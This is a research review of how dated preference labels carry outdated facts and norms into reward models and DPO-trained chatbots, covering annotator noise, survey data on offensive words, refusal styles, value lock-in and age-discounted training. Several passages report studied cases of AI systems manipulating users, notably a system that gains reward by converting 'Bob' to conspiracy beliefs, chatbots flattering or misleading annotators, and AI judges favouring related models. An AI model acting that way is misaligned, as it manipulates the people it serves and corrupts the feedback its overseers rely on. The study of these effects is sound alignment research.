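Two labels from the same person on the same case disagree more often than these figures suggest, because either label may differ from the person's usual answer. If each label did so independently at these rates, the two would disagree about 11% of the time at the low end and 32% at the high end.

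Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent. Much of that gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. In three of four tests, errors for the least consistent group also grew with the number of questions answered since training, which is a better sign of real change.

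Participants who were more consistent came to rely on fewer of the eight facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a developer can't tell which from the choices alone, and that people would have to explain their reasons. The sessions spanned only about two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about change over years. It is more useful as a measure of the noise that any slower change has to exceed.

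If a share p of people prefer the disclaimer and each label has a chance f of being reversed at random, the share of labels favoring it is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. When f is below one half, these reversals pull the share toward 50% but never past it, so they can't turn a majority into a minority. If most labels in large samples favored the disclaimer in 2022 and most opposed it in 2026, something other than random error changed.

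In the opening example, the majority only shrank, from 70% to 55%. If the 2022 labels were perfectly reliable, the 2026 annotators would have had to contradict their own views 37.5% of the time to produce that drop, well above the 20% for the hardest kidney cases. Sampling error is a more likely explanation, but with 100 people in each group it would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so the two groups probably do differ. We can't tell from these labels whether people changed their minds or the company recruited different people.

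Some noise affects a whole batch of labels at once. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a sentence pattern in research papers, including whether they found each one annoying. When the researchers slipped in 80 repeats, one annotator gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch.

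If one batch came from 2022 and the other from 2026, a jump like that would look like a trend. The Arena votes show the same thing on a larger scale, because allowing for events that affect all of a week's votes more than doubles the margin of error. A company comparing two years would therefore do better to collect several small batches each year than one large one.

### Words that became more or less acceptable

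Some of the best dated evidence on wording comes from broadcasting regulators, who have surveyed the public about the same words for years. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025) reports a survey of 1,501 adults in New Zealand in September 2025, with comparable figures from 2021, 2018 and 2013. Respondents said whether each of 31 words was totally acceptable, totally unacceptable in every kind of broadcast, or acceptable depending on the programme.

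Between 2021 and 2025, 15 of the 26 words in both surveys became less acceptable, two of them by nine points. Only "mental" became more acceptable, as the share of people calling it totally unacceptable fell from 26% to 20%. Changes from 2018 to 2021 were more mixed. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Audiences less tolerant of racial or cultural slurs, more relaxed over F-word* reports that people became less tolerant of racial insults but more tolerant of blasphemy and swearing in that period. The Guardian's *Viewers draw the line at racist or transphobic language* reports a similar split in Britain, where the regulator Ofcom compared attitudes with those five years earlier.

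A reward model with a single general measure of offensiveness could not match both changes. If new labels trained it to penalize swearing less, it might also penalize slurs less.

Among New Zealanders who knew the phrase "Jesus Fucking Christ", 64% called it totally unacceptable in 2013, 55% in 2018, 46% in 2021 and 53% in 2025. Suppose a chatbot writes two versions of a comedy sketch, one with this phrase and one with a milder oath, and annotators choose the milder version if they find the phrase totally unacceptable and the stronger version if they don't. This simplifies the survey, which asked about broadcasting and offered a middle answer, but it turns the results into preference pairs.

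The milder sketch then wins in 2013 and 2018, loses in 2021, and wins again in 2025. A reward model trained only on the 2021 labels would give it a 46% chance of being preferred in 2025, which is seven points too low. One trained on equal numbers of labels from 2013, 2018 and 2021 would give it 55%, which is two points too high. In this case, discarding the older labels as out of date would have made the prediction less accurate.

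These changes are larger than sampling error would usually produce, since the 2025 survey had a margin of error of at most 2.5 points. But each survey questioned different people. The 2025 results are weighted to match the census for age, gender, region and ethnicity, but not religion. The Broadcasting Standards Authority found Christians less tolerant of the phrase than people without a faith, so a sample with a different share of Christians could shift the figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

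#### Whose usage?

Standards also differ between groups within a single year. In New Zealand, older women were generally the least tolerant of strong language and older men the most, and Pacific peoples were less accepting than other ethnic groups. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ annotators rated online comments as more toxic than a control group did. The paper describes it as unclear whether such disagreements hold for the same data at different times.

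A developer who switches annotators between two dates can mistake a difference between communities for a change over time. In that case, the newer labels are no more authoritative than the older ones, and the developer might reasonably follow one community's usage for a model that tutors children and another's for one that writes comedy.

Context matters at least as much as date, so a label that records only the date leaves out important information. Averaged over the 31 words, 75% of New Zealanders found the language totally or fairly unacceptable from the host of a breakfast radio show, compared with 56% in late-evening stand-up comedy. This measure is slightly broader than the one for changes over time, but the 19-point gap is about twice the largest four-year change for any word.

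#### Old labels for hateful language

Research on hate speech shows that language changes, but little of it shows that people's labels for the same text change. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts written from 2017 to 2022 and found that the year-by-year results disagreed with results on fixed benchmarks. A model may do poorly on posts from 2022 because of new slang, even if everyone would have given those posts the same labels in 2017. To measure a change in labels, researchers would have to have people relabel posts from 2017 now, including posts with slurs that the targeted group has since reclaimed.

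*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) compiles 19 English words that acquired a derogatory sense while keeping a neutral one. "Snowflake", for example, is now a political insult but still refers to the weather. A reward model can't judge such a word correctly by date alone, because whether it is offensive also depends on the sentence.

Franzese and colleagues also warn that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive, which is the opposite of the error that old labels would cause. To avoid this, the researchers hid each word from their model and showed it only the dictionary definitions. If a company used a recent AI judge to relabel old data, the judge might penalize answers that were unremarkable when they were written.

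Some apparent changes in convention come from fixing a model's errors. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first and fifth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. The first performed poorly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and the fifth treated identity terms more evenly. The developers had corrected a bias in the model, so the different scores don't show that public opinion about the words had changed.

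### Refusals without apologies

Conventions for refusing a request have changed quickly, at least on the chatbots' side. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. For models released by early 2026, the figure was between 0% and 4%. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while most of the newer models usually said the request was harmful or wrong.

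These are changes in what models write. Li and colleagues did not ask users for their opinion of the changes, and did not establish whether the developers dropped the apology deliberately or as a side effect of other training.

Each study that did ask users did so at only one date. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, although participants were still more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. People disliked bare refusals in both studies, but the designs differed, so comparing their figures would not reveal a trend.

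Old comparisons could still favor apologies even if nobody asked for them. Suppose that in early 2024 annotators compared refusals with answers that complied with a harmful request, and preferred the refusals. Nearly every refusal from these companies' models began with an apology, so apologies would have appeared in the preferred answers but not in the rejected ones. A reward model trained on those pairs might learn to reward the apology itself, then give a lower score to a 2026 refusal that is equally firm and more helpful but doesn't apologize.

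No one appears to have tested whether a reward model trained on preference data from 2024 gives lower scores to refusals that lack an apology. If it does, the low scores would not mean that users in 2024 wanted an apology, because the annotators never had to choose between a refusal with one and a refusal without. A company could find out what users want now by asking them to compare pairs of refusals that differ only in the apology, then repeat the same pairs in later years to see whether their preferences change.

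## How do old judgments pass into later models?

A low score for a newer answer starts to matter when developers train a policy on that score. Suppose that, before this training, a policy gives the newer answer to a question 90% of the time and the older one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the newer answer 1.39 points lower, the margin that 800 old labels and 200 new ones produced.

Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that depends on the margin m and on τ, the price of moving away from the reference model:

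odds after training = odds before training × e^(m/τ).

The odds start at nine to one in favor of the newer answer.

| τ | Odds multiplied by | Newer answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 36% |
| 0.1 | about one millionth | less than 0.001% |

When τ is below about 0.63, the policy ends up favoring the older answer. Its weights may still contain the newer fact, but training has taught the policy not to use it.

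The policy can also become far more one-sided than the labelers were. One label in five favored the newer answer, yet at τ = 0.1 the policy gives that answer less than once in 100,000 attempts. A high τ doesn't fully protect against this, because developers often train in several rounds. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, the same factor applies again. At τ = 1, the newer answer's share falls to 69% after one round, 36% after two and 12% after three.

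These figures describe the best policy under the formula, and real training may stop well short of it. They also assume the policy chooses between only two answers. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy using a reward model built on deliberately old labels and then counted the newer facts that disappeared.

### Losing new facts when every label is right

Preference training can suppress newer facts even without an outdated label, as it did in the experiment by Yamamoto and Kawahara. Their full results separate questions that named a period from questions that did not:

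| Question | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, period named | 90.5% | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| New fact, no period named | 88.0% | 63.3% | 98.9% |
| Old fact, period named | 78.2% | 82.3% | 95.4% |
| Old fact, no period named | 97.4% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |

Accuracy on questions about new facts fell by 30 points even when the question named the period, while accuracy on old facts with a named period rose by four points. Ordinary DPO left the model worse overall than it had been after training on the text alone.

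This happens because DPO's first step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, whatever the two contain. If the preferred answer is a reference that gives only a new coach's name, and the rejected answer is the model's own full sentence with the same name, DPO lowers the probability of that sentence, including the correct name. In most of the pairs, the rejected answer was factually correct, so the training largely made correct answers less likely.

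Removing the pairs that differ only in style would still leave training pushing the model toward the preferred style, because the remaining pairs contrast the same two styles. Yamamoto and Kawahara give an example with five pairs, in which two differ in both fact and style and three differ only in style. Ordinary DPO takes two steps toward the right facts and five toward the preferred style. Without the three style-only pairs, it would still take two steps toward that style. The modified method reverses those three pairs and gives each a weight of 2/3, so the steps toward style add up to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, and the two steps toward the facts remain.

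They checked this on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that the model had to answer from memory. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training. The best result from ordinary DPO with style-only pairs removed was 56.5%, correcting for length alone gave 57.3%, and reversing the style-only pairs gave 59.2%. The gains are small, and the modified method's result varied by almost two points between training runs, so the changing facts are stronger evidence.

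This finding is about DPO pairs, not an old reward model. If both problems are present, style and an old label could each cause a policy to lose a new fact.

Such a loss may take little data to repair. Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that preference training mostly changes which knowledge a model brings out, and leaves most of its stored knowledge in place. They estimate that matching the gain from about 11 million tokens of preference data on QuALITY would have taken another 409 million tokens of text. But they started from a model that had just learned the material, and didn't test whether the method could restore facts that ordinary DPO had already suppressed.

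### How a judgment outlives its label

Developers seldom build datasets from nothing, so an old label can do harm beyond its first use. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular post-training datasets, which developers use after a model's initial training on text. They traced these to 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

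Material can travel along those links unnoticed. A dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark, although its makers had not knowingly included the benchmark. Li and colleagues also found that general-purpose datasets with no traceable ancestor fell from 41 in 2024 to five in 2025. Part of that drop may be an artefact, since they worked backward from datasets that were already popular, and recent ones have had less time to be picked up. Their survey covers post-training data of every kind and doesn't record when anyone judged a preference pair, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that old preference labels spread in the same way.

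Developers also reuse the preference labels themselves. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They also report that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. A mistake in one popular dataset could therefore appear in many reward models.

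Liu and colleagues had people check some of the labels they found and used an automatic stage for pairs that people had never labelled. In that stage, they kept an existing label without review if the current reward model gave it more than a 50% chance of being right. Otherwise, they used other language models to decide the label, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

Suppose that AI judges of different ages had made the 1,000 comparisons behind the margin of −1.39. A reward model fitted to them gives the older answer an 80% chance, so the 800 older labels, which agree with it, would pass without review, while the 200 newest, which disagree, would be reviewed. Those 200 might be kept if the reviewing models were up to date. But the five attributes that Liu and colleagues recorded for each pair did not include a date, so a reviewer would have no direct sign that those labels were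 newer. This is an inference from the rule, since they did not sort their results by age.

The effect is stronger when a reward model produces the labels. Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability that the older answer in a pair is better. If it always labels the higher-scoring answer as better, the older answer will win every time, and a second reward model trained on these labels would get no information about the other 20%. Drawing each label at random according to the first model's probabilities would preserve the split but make the data noisier.

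Models now also help produce the next set of labels. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for images and text whose developers had their latest reward models rank answers in advance to guide human annotators. They did this to save effort, but the rankings could plausibly tilt annotators toward the earlier judgments. In *Anyprefer* (2025), a judge model and the policy generate preference pairs together, DPO trains the policy on them, and the improved policy helps generate the next batch. This can continue for many rounds, so even a mild preference for an older answer could build up.

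The last step is grading. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that AI judges favor models trained on data from the judge itself, from its ancestor or descendant, or from another model in the same family. The experiments tested the effect of these relationships, not of dates. But related models are likely to share outdated facts and habits too, so a judge would be unlikely to mark down answers that contain them.

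There is evidence for each kind of reuse, but nobody appears to have traced a single dated preference from an annotator's label through a reward model, a synthetic dataset and a new policy to a later judge.

### From old labels to fixed norms

Anyone who checks the record can stop an outdated fact, such as an old count of Saturn's moons, from passing into later models. Outdated norms are harder to correct, because the people who supply the next labels may have picked up some of their standards from models trained on the last ones. The fear is that this leads to what researchers call value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes dominant and hard to change.

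*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the argument. Reinforcement learning normally uses one reward function. The paper instead uses a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another. If no single policy is best according to every reward function, someone has to decide which reward functions should count.

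In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but if it happened he would become a believer and want more. Suppose developers learn Bob's reward function once, after he has become a believer, and then keep it fixed. The best policy under that function keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Learning the reward function again may not help, since Bob would ask to stay as he is.

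A fixed reward can also change a person instead of keeping him the same. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that maximises his original wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

These thought experiments use small numbers and fit some kinds of training better than others. Carroll and colleagues liken the fixed reward to training a chatbot over long simulated conversations with a reward model learned beforehand. They liken ordinary chatbot training, in which annotators judge finished answers, to objectives that use a person's final verdict or look only one step ahead. With a final verdict, they warn that a chatbot may flatter or mislead its annotators, which is a different fault from holding on to old values.

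#### How far behind people fall

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put numbers on the delay. In their model, every person has an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values and pulls the person toward it. The person also learns from surroundings that reward different values as time passes. Write α for the strength of the assistant's pull, λ for the speed at which its estimate updates, and w for the speed at which the person learns from the surroundings. If the surroundings drift steadily, the person trails them by

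(α + λ) / (λ · w) steps.

With the default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), that is 40 steps. It would be 20 without the assistant's influence and 24 with an assistant that updates five times as fast, so in this model frequent updating removes most of the harm.

Sudden changes can do more damage. In a simulation with one extreme shock, people whose assistants influenced them weakly recovered quickly, while those strongly influenced remained badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants, because each assistant still agreed with its owner, so they had no reason to distrust it.

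The conclusion that a stronger pull is worse follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The assistant can pull people only toward their past values, and the surroundings define which values are best. The model therefore has no harmful fashions for an assistant to protect people from. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. They also find that strong alignment provides consistency when norms are stable.

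#### Whether users' opinions narrow

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people and a chatbot learning from each other. In the model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate the same quantity. Each person takes measurements and also consults the AI, which pools everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

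Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. The group settles on the truth if (N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ is one or less, and is certain never to if it is greater than one. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to keep the group from settling on the truth. A chatbot with millions of users doesn't automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give less weight to the views of a larger group.

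In a simulation, a small language model played both the authority and the 100 people who consulted it, whose opinions were taken from Reddit. On each of four topics, the opinions gathered near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no new evidence. Because the same model played every part, its biases may have produced some of the agreement.

Qiu and colleagues also studied about 838,000 real chatbot conversations from a one-year period. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and this variety turned downward at each of three changes of GPT version. Over the whole period, however, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They say they can't be sure why the drops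 occurred.

Even a firm result here would be weak evidence that old norms persist, because opinions can also become less varied when people converge on a new view. Under the hypothesis, the drops also come from new versions trained on more recent human data, which is nearly the opposite of a reward model that has kept its old labels.

#### A test with nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a test of whether training methods can keep up with changing values. They collected historical texts from 1221 to 2022 and trained versions of Llama 3 on each century's writing to stand in for its people. A method then has to follow the changing values, predict them, or avoid holding them back when the stand-ins also learn from the AI it trains.

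The results don't favor one approach. With DPO, retraining on each century's preferences scored highest for following, at 7.03, while methods that extrapolated the trend scored between 6.62 and 6.95. With a separate reward model, the best extrapolating method scored 6.75 and plain retraining scored 4.28, but another extrapolating method scored just 0.58. DPO outscored the separate reward model in 13 of 15 direct comparisons. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a reward model may bring in biases from its starting weights, which would fit the finding that reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherit different values.

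They call these results exploratory and say their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Each stand-in began as a modern model, so the 13th-century one probably still reflects much of the 21st century. The published results also don't include a model that stopped learning in an earlier century, so they compare ways of updating but can't show how much harm a failure to update would do.

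### Can new labels or written rules undo an old preference?

Labels do get replaced, which is the most practical reply to the fear of lock-in. Liu and colleagues discarded 14 million of their 40 million pairs. When they reversed the labels on discarded pairs and trained on those too, their best reward model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. New judgments from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved a reward model by 0.4 points, while those from annotators with detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants improved it by 3.2. The second group had to use a search engine for questions of fact, which would have caught many outdated answers.

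A developer may not need to replace every old label. In an early run, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of what they had at the time, and it beat the best earlier open reward model, which was far larger. The result suggests that a modest number of good labels can be more useful than a mass of doubtful ones, though the study didn't compare old labels with new ones.

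The formula for the policy leads to a similar result, with one exception. If new labels change the margin from −1.39 to +1.39, a policy at τ = 0.5 that had fallen to giving the newer answer 36% of the time returns to 90%. At τ = 0.1, the formula predicts the same recovery, but the policy now gives the newer answer less than once in 100,000 attempts. Training that scores only the policy's own attempts might never include that answer, and so could never reward it. The developer would have to add the newer answer to the training data.

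Developers can also use written principles to avoid passing on old judgments. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to a list of principles, and its choices serve as labels. A developer could also add a bonus to the reward of any answer that follows a written rule. In the running example, a bonus of 1.39 for the newer answer would exactly cancel the effect of the old labels, and the policy would stay at 90% whatever the value of τ. A rule is also easier to inspect than a reward model's weights, and its authors can change it in an afternoon.

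However, a rule such as "use the name that the community itself prefers" works only if the judge applying it knows the current name. Rules also come from particular people at a particular time. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with treating one reward function as the correct one if the choice is good, but they object that making that choice is the hard part and that writing it down doesn't make it easier.

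### When stability is worth having

A developer who always followed the latest ratings would avoid old norms but could end up rewarding a system for changing people's views. Suppose a system maximises Bob's approval at each moment. The first time it shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 points because he dislikes them. Each later time, it gains 100 because he has come to approve. Over three or more steps, its total score is positive, so it benefits from converting him.

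Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two reward functions, where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward by changing the person than by leaving them alone, then over a long enough period every best policy changes the person. Up-to-date labels would not reveal this, since the new Bob really does approve, but a reward model trained on his earlier judgments would give the change a low score.

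People sometimes want such an anchor for themselves. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it to ignore that and order fast food. It is not obvious that the assistant should follow her most recent wish. Keswani and colleagues leave the same question open for moral judgments that shift between sessions. Public standards can also reverse, as New Zealanders' tolerance of one blasphemous phrase did between 2021 and 2025. A model quickly updated to match the first change would have had to be changed back.

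The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes a compromise that gives different weights to a person's past, present and expected future values. Carroll and colleagues consider two other approaches. A system could follow the preferences people would have developed without it, but then it could never help anyone think better than they would have alone. Or it could act only when every reward function the person might come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be much use.

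The argument for stability does not apply to facts, because nobody benefits from a chatbot that keeps saying Saturn has 146 moons after the count has changed. It is fairly weak for conventions such as the opening disclaimer, where a wrong guess mainly annoys people. It is strongest for moral judgments, but there it depends on why people's ratings changed. If people changed their minds after hearing better arguments, the old labels preserve views they had good reason to drop. If a chatbot persuaded them, the old labels may be the best record of what they thought before.

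A preference label doesn't record why a judgment changed, but an experiment could show whether chatbots contributed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. If those users' moral judgments then moved away from other users', a developer would have reason to be wary of similar shifts in its newest labels.

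## Should older comparisons count for less?

A developer that trusts its newest labels most can make them count for more without discarding the old ones. The simplest way is to multiply each comparison's effect on training by a weight that shrinks as the comparison ages. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) applied this to DPO in *Right Now, Wrong Then* and called the method non-stationary DPO.

### Discounting by age

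The method starts by letting the reward change over time. Each preference pair carries a time step t, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)).

Training doesn't try to recover the reward for every past step. It looks only for the reward at the current step, T, and treats each old pair as weaker evidence about it. For a reward model that outputs a score, the loss on one pair would be

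−γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(r(winner, T) − r(loser, T)).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A pair from the latest step, T − 1, has weight 1, a pair from the step before has weight γ, and so on back. Putting DPO's expression for the reward into this formula gives the loss that Son and colleagues use:

L = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h), where h = τ · log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − τ · log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)).

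Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. A lower γ makes an old pair change the policy less, but in the same direction.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the old answer in periods 1 to 8 and the new one in periods 9 and 10, and ordinary training gave the new answer a 20% chance. Set T = 11. The new labels now have a total weight of 100 · (1 + γ) and the old ones 100 · (γ² + … + γ⁹), so the new answer's fitted chance is

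(1 − γ²) / (1 − γ¹⁰).

The last column of this table gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would produce an equally precise estimate. (It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.)

| γ | New answer's chance | Equivalent number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 29% | 918 |
| 0.72 | 50% | 570 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 299 |

Without a discount, the new answer would draw level at the end of period 16. A discount factor of 0.9 barely helps, because the new answer would still pull ahead only at the end of period 13. With a factor of 0.5, it would pull ahead immediately, but the 1,000 comparisons would count as only 299.

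The wider margin of error would be acceptable if it affected only this question, but the discount applies to the whole archive, including all the pairs about whether a program runs or an explanation is clear. Nothing has changed on those matters, yet the margin of error on each becomes about 1.8 times as wide.

Discounting older comparisons also can't teach a model an answer that appears in no pair. The company has no comparison involving 274 moons, whatever weight it gives its autumn 2024 label for 146 over 82. If that label was indirectly raising the score for 274, discounting it weakens that effect.

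### How much change the theory allows

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified kind of policy, in which d numbers determine how likely each answer is. Write θ_t for the values that would be best at step t. The proof allows them to change as suddenly as they like, but it limits the total distance they travel:

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B_T.

A single large reversal could use up this allowance, and so could a hundred small shifts. The proof sets γ = 1 − √(B_T / (d · T)), so more change means a steeper discount. With n pairs spread fairly evenly over time, the expected reward of the trained policy then falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of order

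d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithms. To halve this bound, a company would need sixteen times as many pairs. Standard results for preferences that never change require only four times as many. Quadrupling the amount of change doubles the bound.

The theory assumes that B_T is known, but in practice it is hard for a company to know how far opinion has moved. Suppose that in the ten-period example 90% of annotators choose the favorite of the day, each of the two answers has one parameter, and τ is 1. The formula then gives a γ of about 0.62, and the fitted model gives the new answer a 59% chance of being chosen, when the correct figure is 90%.

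The bound is also not very informative when preferences never settle. The proof requires data at every step, so n grows with time. If preferences drift at a steady pace, B_T grows as fast as n, and the bound rises as the archive gets larger, although the actual error would probably level off. The theory gives a much stronger guarantee when changes are occasional.

### Tests with simulated change

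Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences by spreading existing data over 100 artificial time steps and changing the source of the labels partway through. None of their experiments used labels that people had given at different dates. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and measured how often its implicit reward ranked pairs of unseen answers in the order preferred at step 101.

To test a sudden change in preferences, the researchers used UltraFeedback, with labels from the reward model PairRM up to step 50, 65 or 80 and from another, ArmoRM, after that. They also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models' labels differed, from 50% to 100%. When that share was high and the change came late, non-stationary DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to about 20 percentage points.

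The weights explain why. With the last change point, only 20% of the labels came from ArmoRM, but at the γ of 0.95 used in this test, they carried about 65% of the total weight. The policy therefore learned mostly from ArmoRM's labels, while ordinary DPO learned mostly from PairRM's.

The researchers tested gradual change with survey questions about world affairs. The preferences shifted step by step from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

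They also tried adding the time step to the prompt, so the policy could learn which preferences belonged to which period. This made no meaningful difference, even though the last third of the steps all had the newer preferences. Perhaps a language model can't make much use of a bare step number. The "As of" dates in Hossain and colleagues' questions did elicit newer names, but those models had been trained on plenty of text that connected real dates with real office-holders.

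A third set of tests switched from labels for helpfulness to labels for safety. Non-stationary DPO won again, by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. But in the tests with a sudden switch, the researchers used the date of the switch to calculate γ, and a company would usually have to guess that date.

All these changes were far larger than any seen in the Chatbot Arena votes, where people's choices between stronger and weaker models held steady for eight months. When PairRM and ArmoRM disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting older comparisons did not clearly help. It could still help on a single topic where preferences had reversed, as in the ten-period example. The experiments did not measure topics separately, so they can't show whether that gain would outweigh the loss elsewhere.

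That loss did not appear when preferences stayed the same, since non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO. By the formula in the table above, a γ of 0.95 over 100 steps makes 10,000 pairs worth about 3,900, which was apparently enough for this task. But with only 500 test pairs, a loss of a point or two would have been hard to detect.

### What happened with real dated labels

Meta has published something closer to a real test. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a reward model on all their preference data up to 23 September 2024, then trained new versions as batches arrived in October, November and December. Older batches kept their full place in the training data. The table gives each version's accuracy on pairs from finished conversations:

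| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every version did much worse on batches it had not yet trained on. Differences between the batches, such as which chatbots had written the answers, are a more likely cause than a steady drift in tastes. If tastes had been drifting steadily, the September version should have been less accurate on December's pairs than on October's, but it was equally accurate on both.

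Old and new labels also seem to have been compatible. Training on both slightly raised accuracy on the September batch, when it should have lowered it if later annotators had reversed many earlier judgments. Discounting older labels would therefore have corrected little, although Nie and colleagues did not test it.

They credit their annotation guidelines, which they kept nearly constant. That is plausible, but it makes the result weaker evidence about users' preferences, because annotators who follow the same rules will give similar labels even if public taste has changed. Four months is also a short time for conventions to change.

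Meta did have to correct one convention during the project, the use of emojis. A version of the chatbot released after the launch used far too many, so Meta adjusted the guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer. A company that changes its own guidelines knows exactly when the old labels stopped applying and which kind of answer they concern, so it has no reason to discount everything else from the same month.

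### Windows, and how to choose one

A sliding window keeps the latest labels at full weight and drops the rest. In the ten-period example, a window of three periods keeps 300 comparisons, about the same as the 299 that a γ of 0.5 leaves. It gives the new answer a 67% chance, compared with 75% from discounting. One period later, the window holds only new labels and gives the new answer 100%, compared with 88% from discounting. A window is therefore better once it holds only labels made after the change, but it can be worse before then.

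Son and colleagues compared discounting with a sliding window in a small synthetic problem without a language model. Preferences shifted during the middle third of 100 steps and then stayed fixed. A window of 33 steps, which contained only settled preferences, eventually matched discounting but needed more training. Wider windows included conflicting labels, which lowered accuracy. Discounting kept accuracy above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so a poor choice of γ mattered less than a poor choice of window size.

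A company can decide how much to discount older comparisons by testing several settings on its newest data. The best evidence for favouring recent data comes from tasks other than preference labelling. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of expert labels. Drawing all the examples from the most recent year, instead of from every earlier year, raised accuracy on the following year's cases by an average of 2.63 points. It helped in every year and with every number of labels they tried.

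When Thomas and colleagues trained models from scratch, those trained on the most recent five years of data usually predicted the next year's web text and medical papers better than those trained on the full history. The same did not hold for scientific preprints. They advise developers to sample old data less often instead of discarding it, and to choose the mixture by its results on recent examples. Testing on the latest year identified the better of the two mixtures 97% of the time, while on web text, a five-year-old test was no better than chance.

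A company could choose γ the same way, but it would need cleaner labels than usual. In another of Meta's experiments, three people judged each pair. When tested against one person's label, reward models that output a score seemed to barely improve with training, going from 59% accuracy to between 59% and 60%. On pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. A company that tested several values of γ against single labels might easily see no difference between them.

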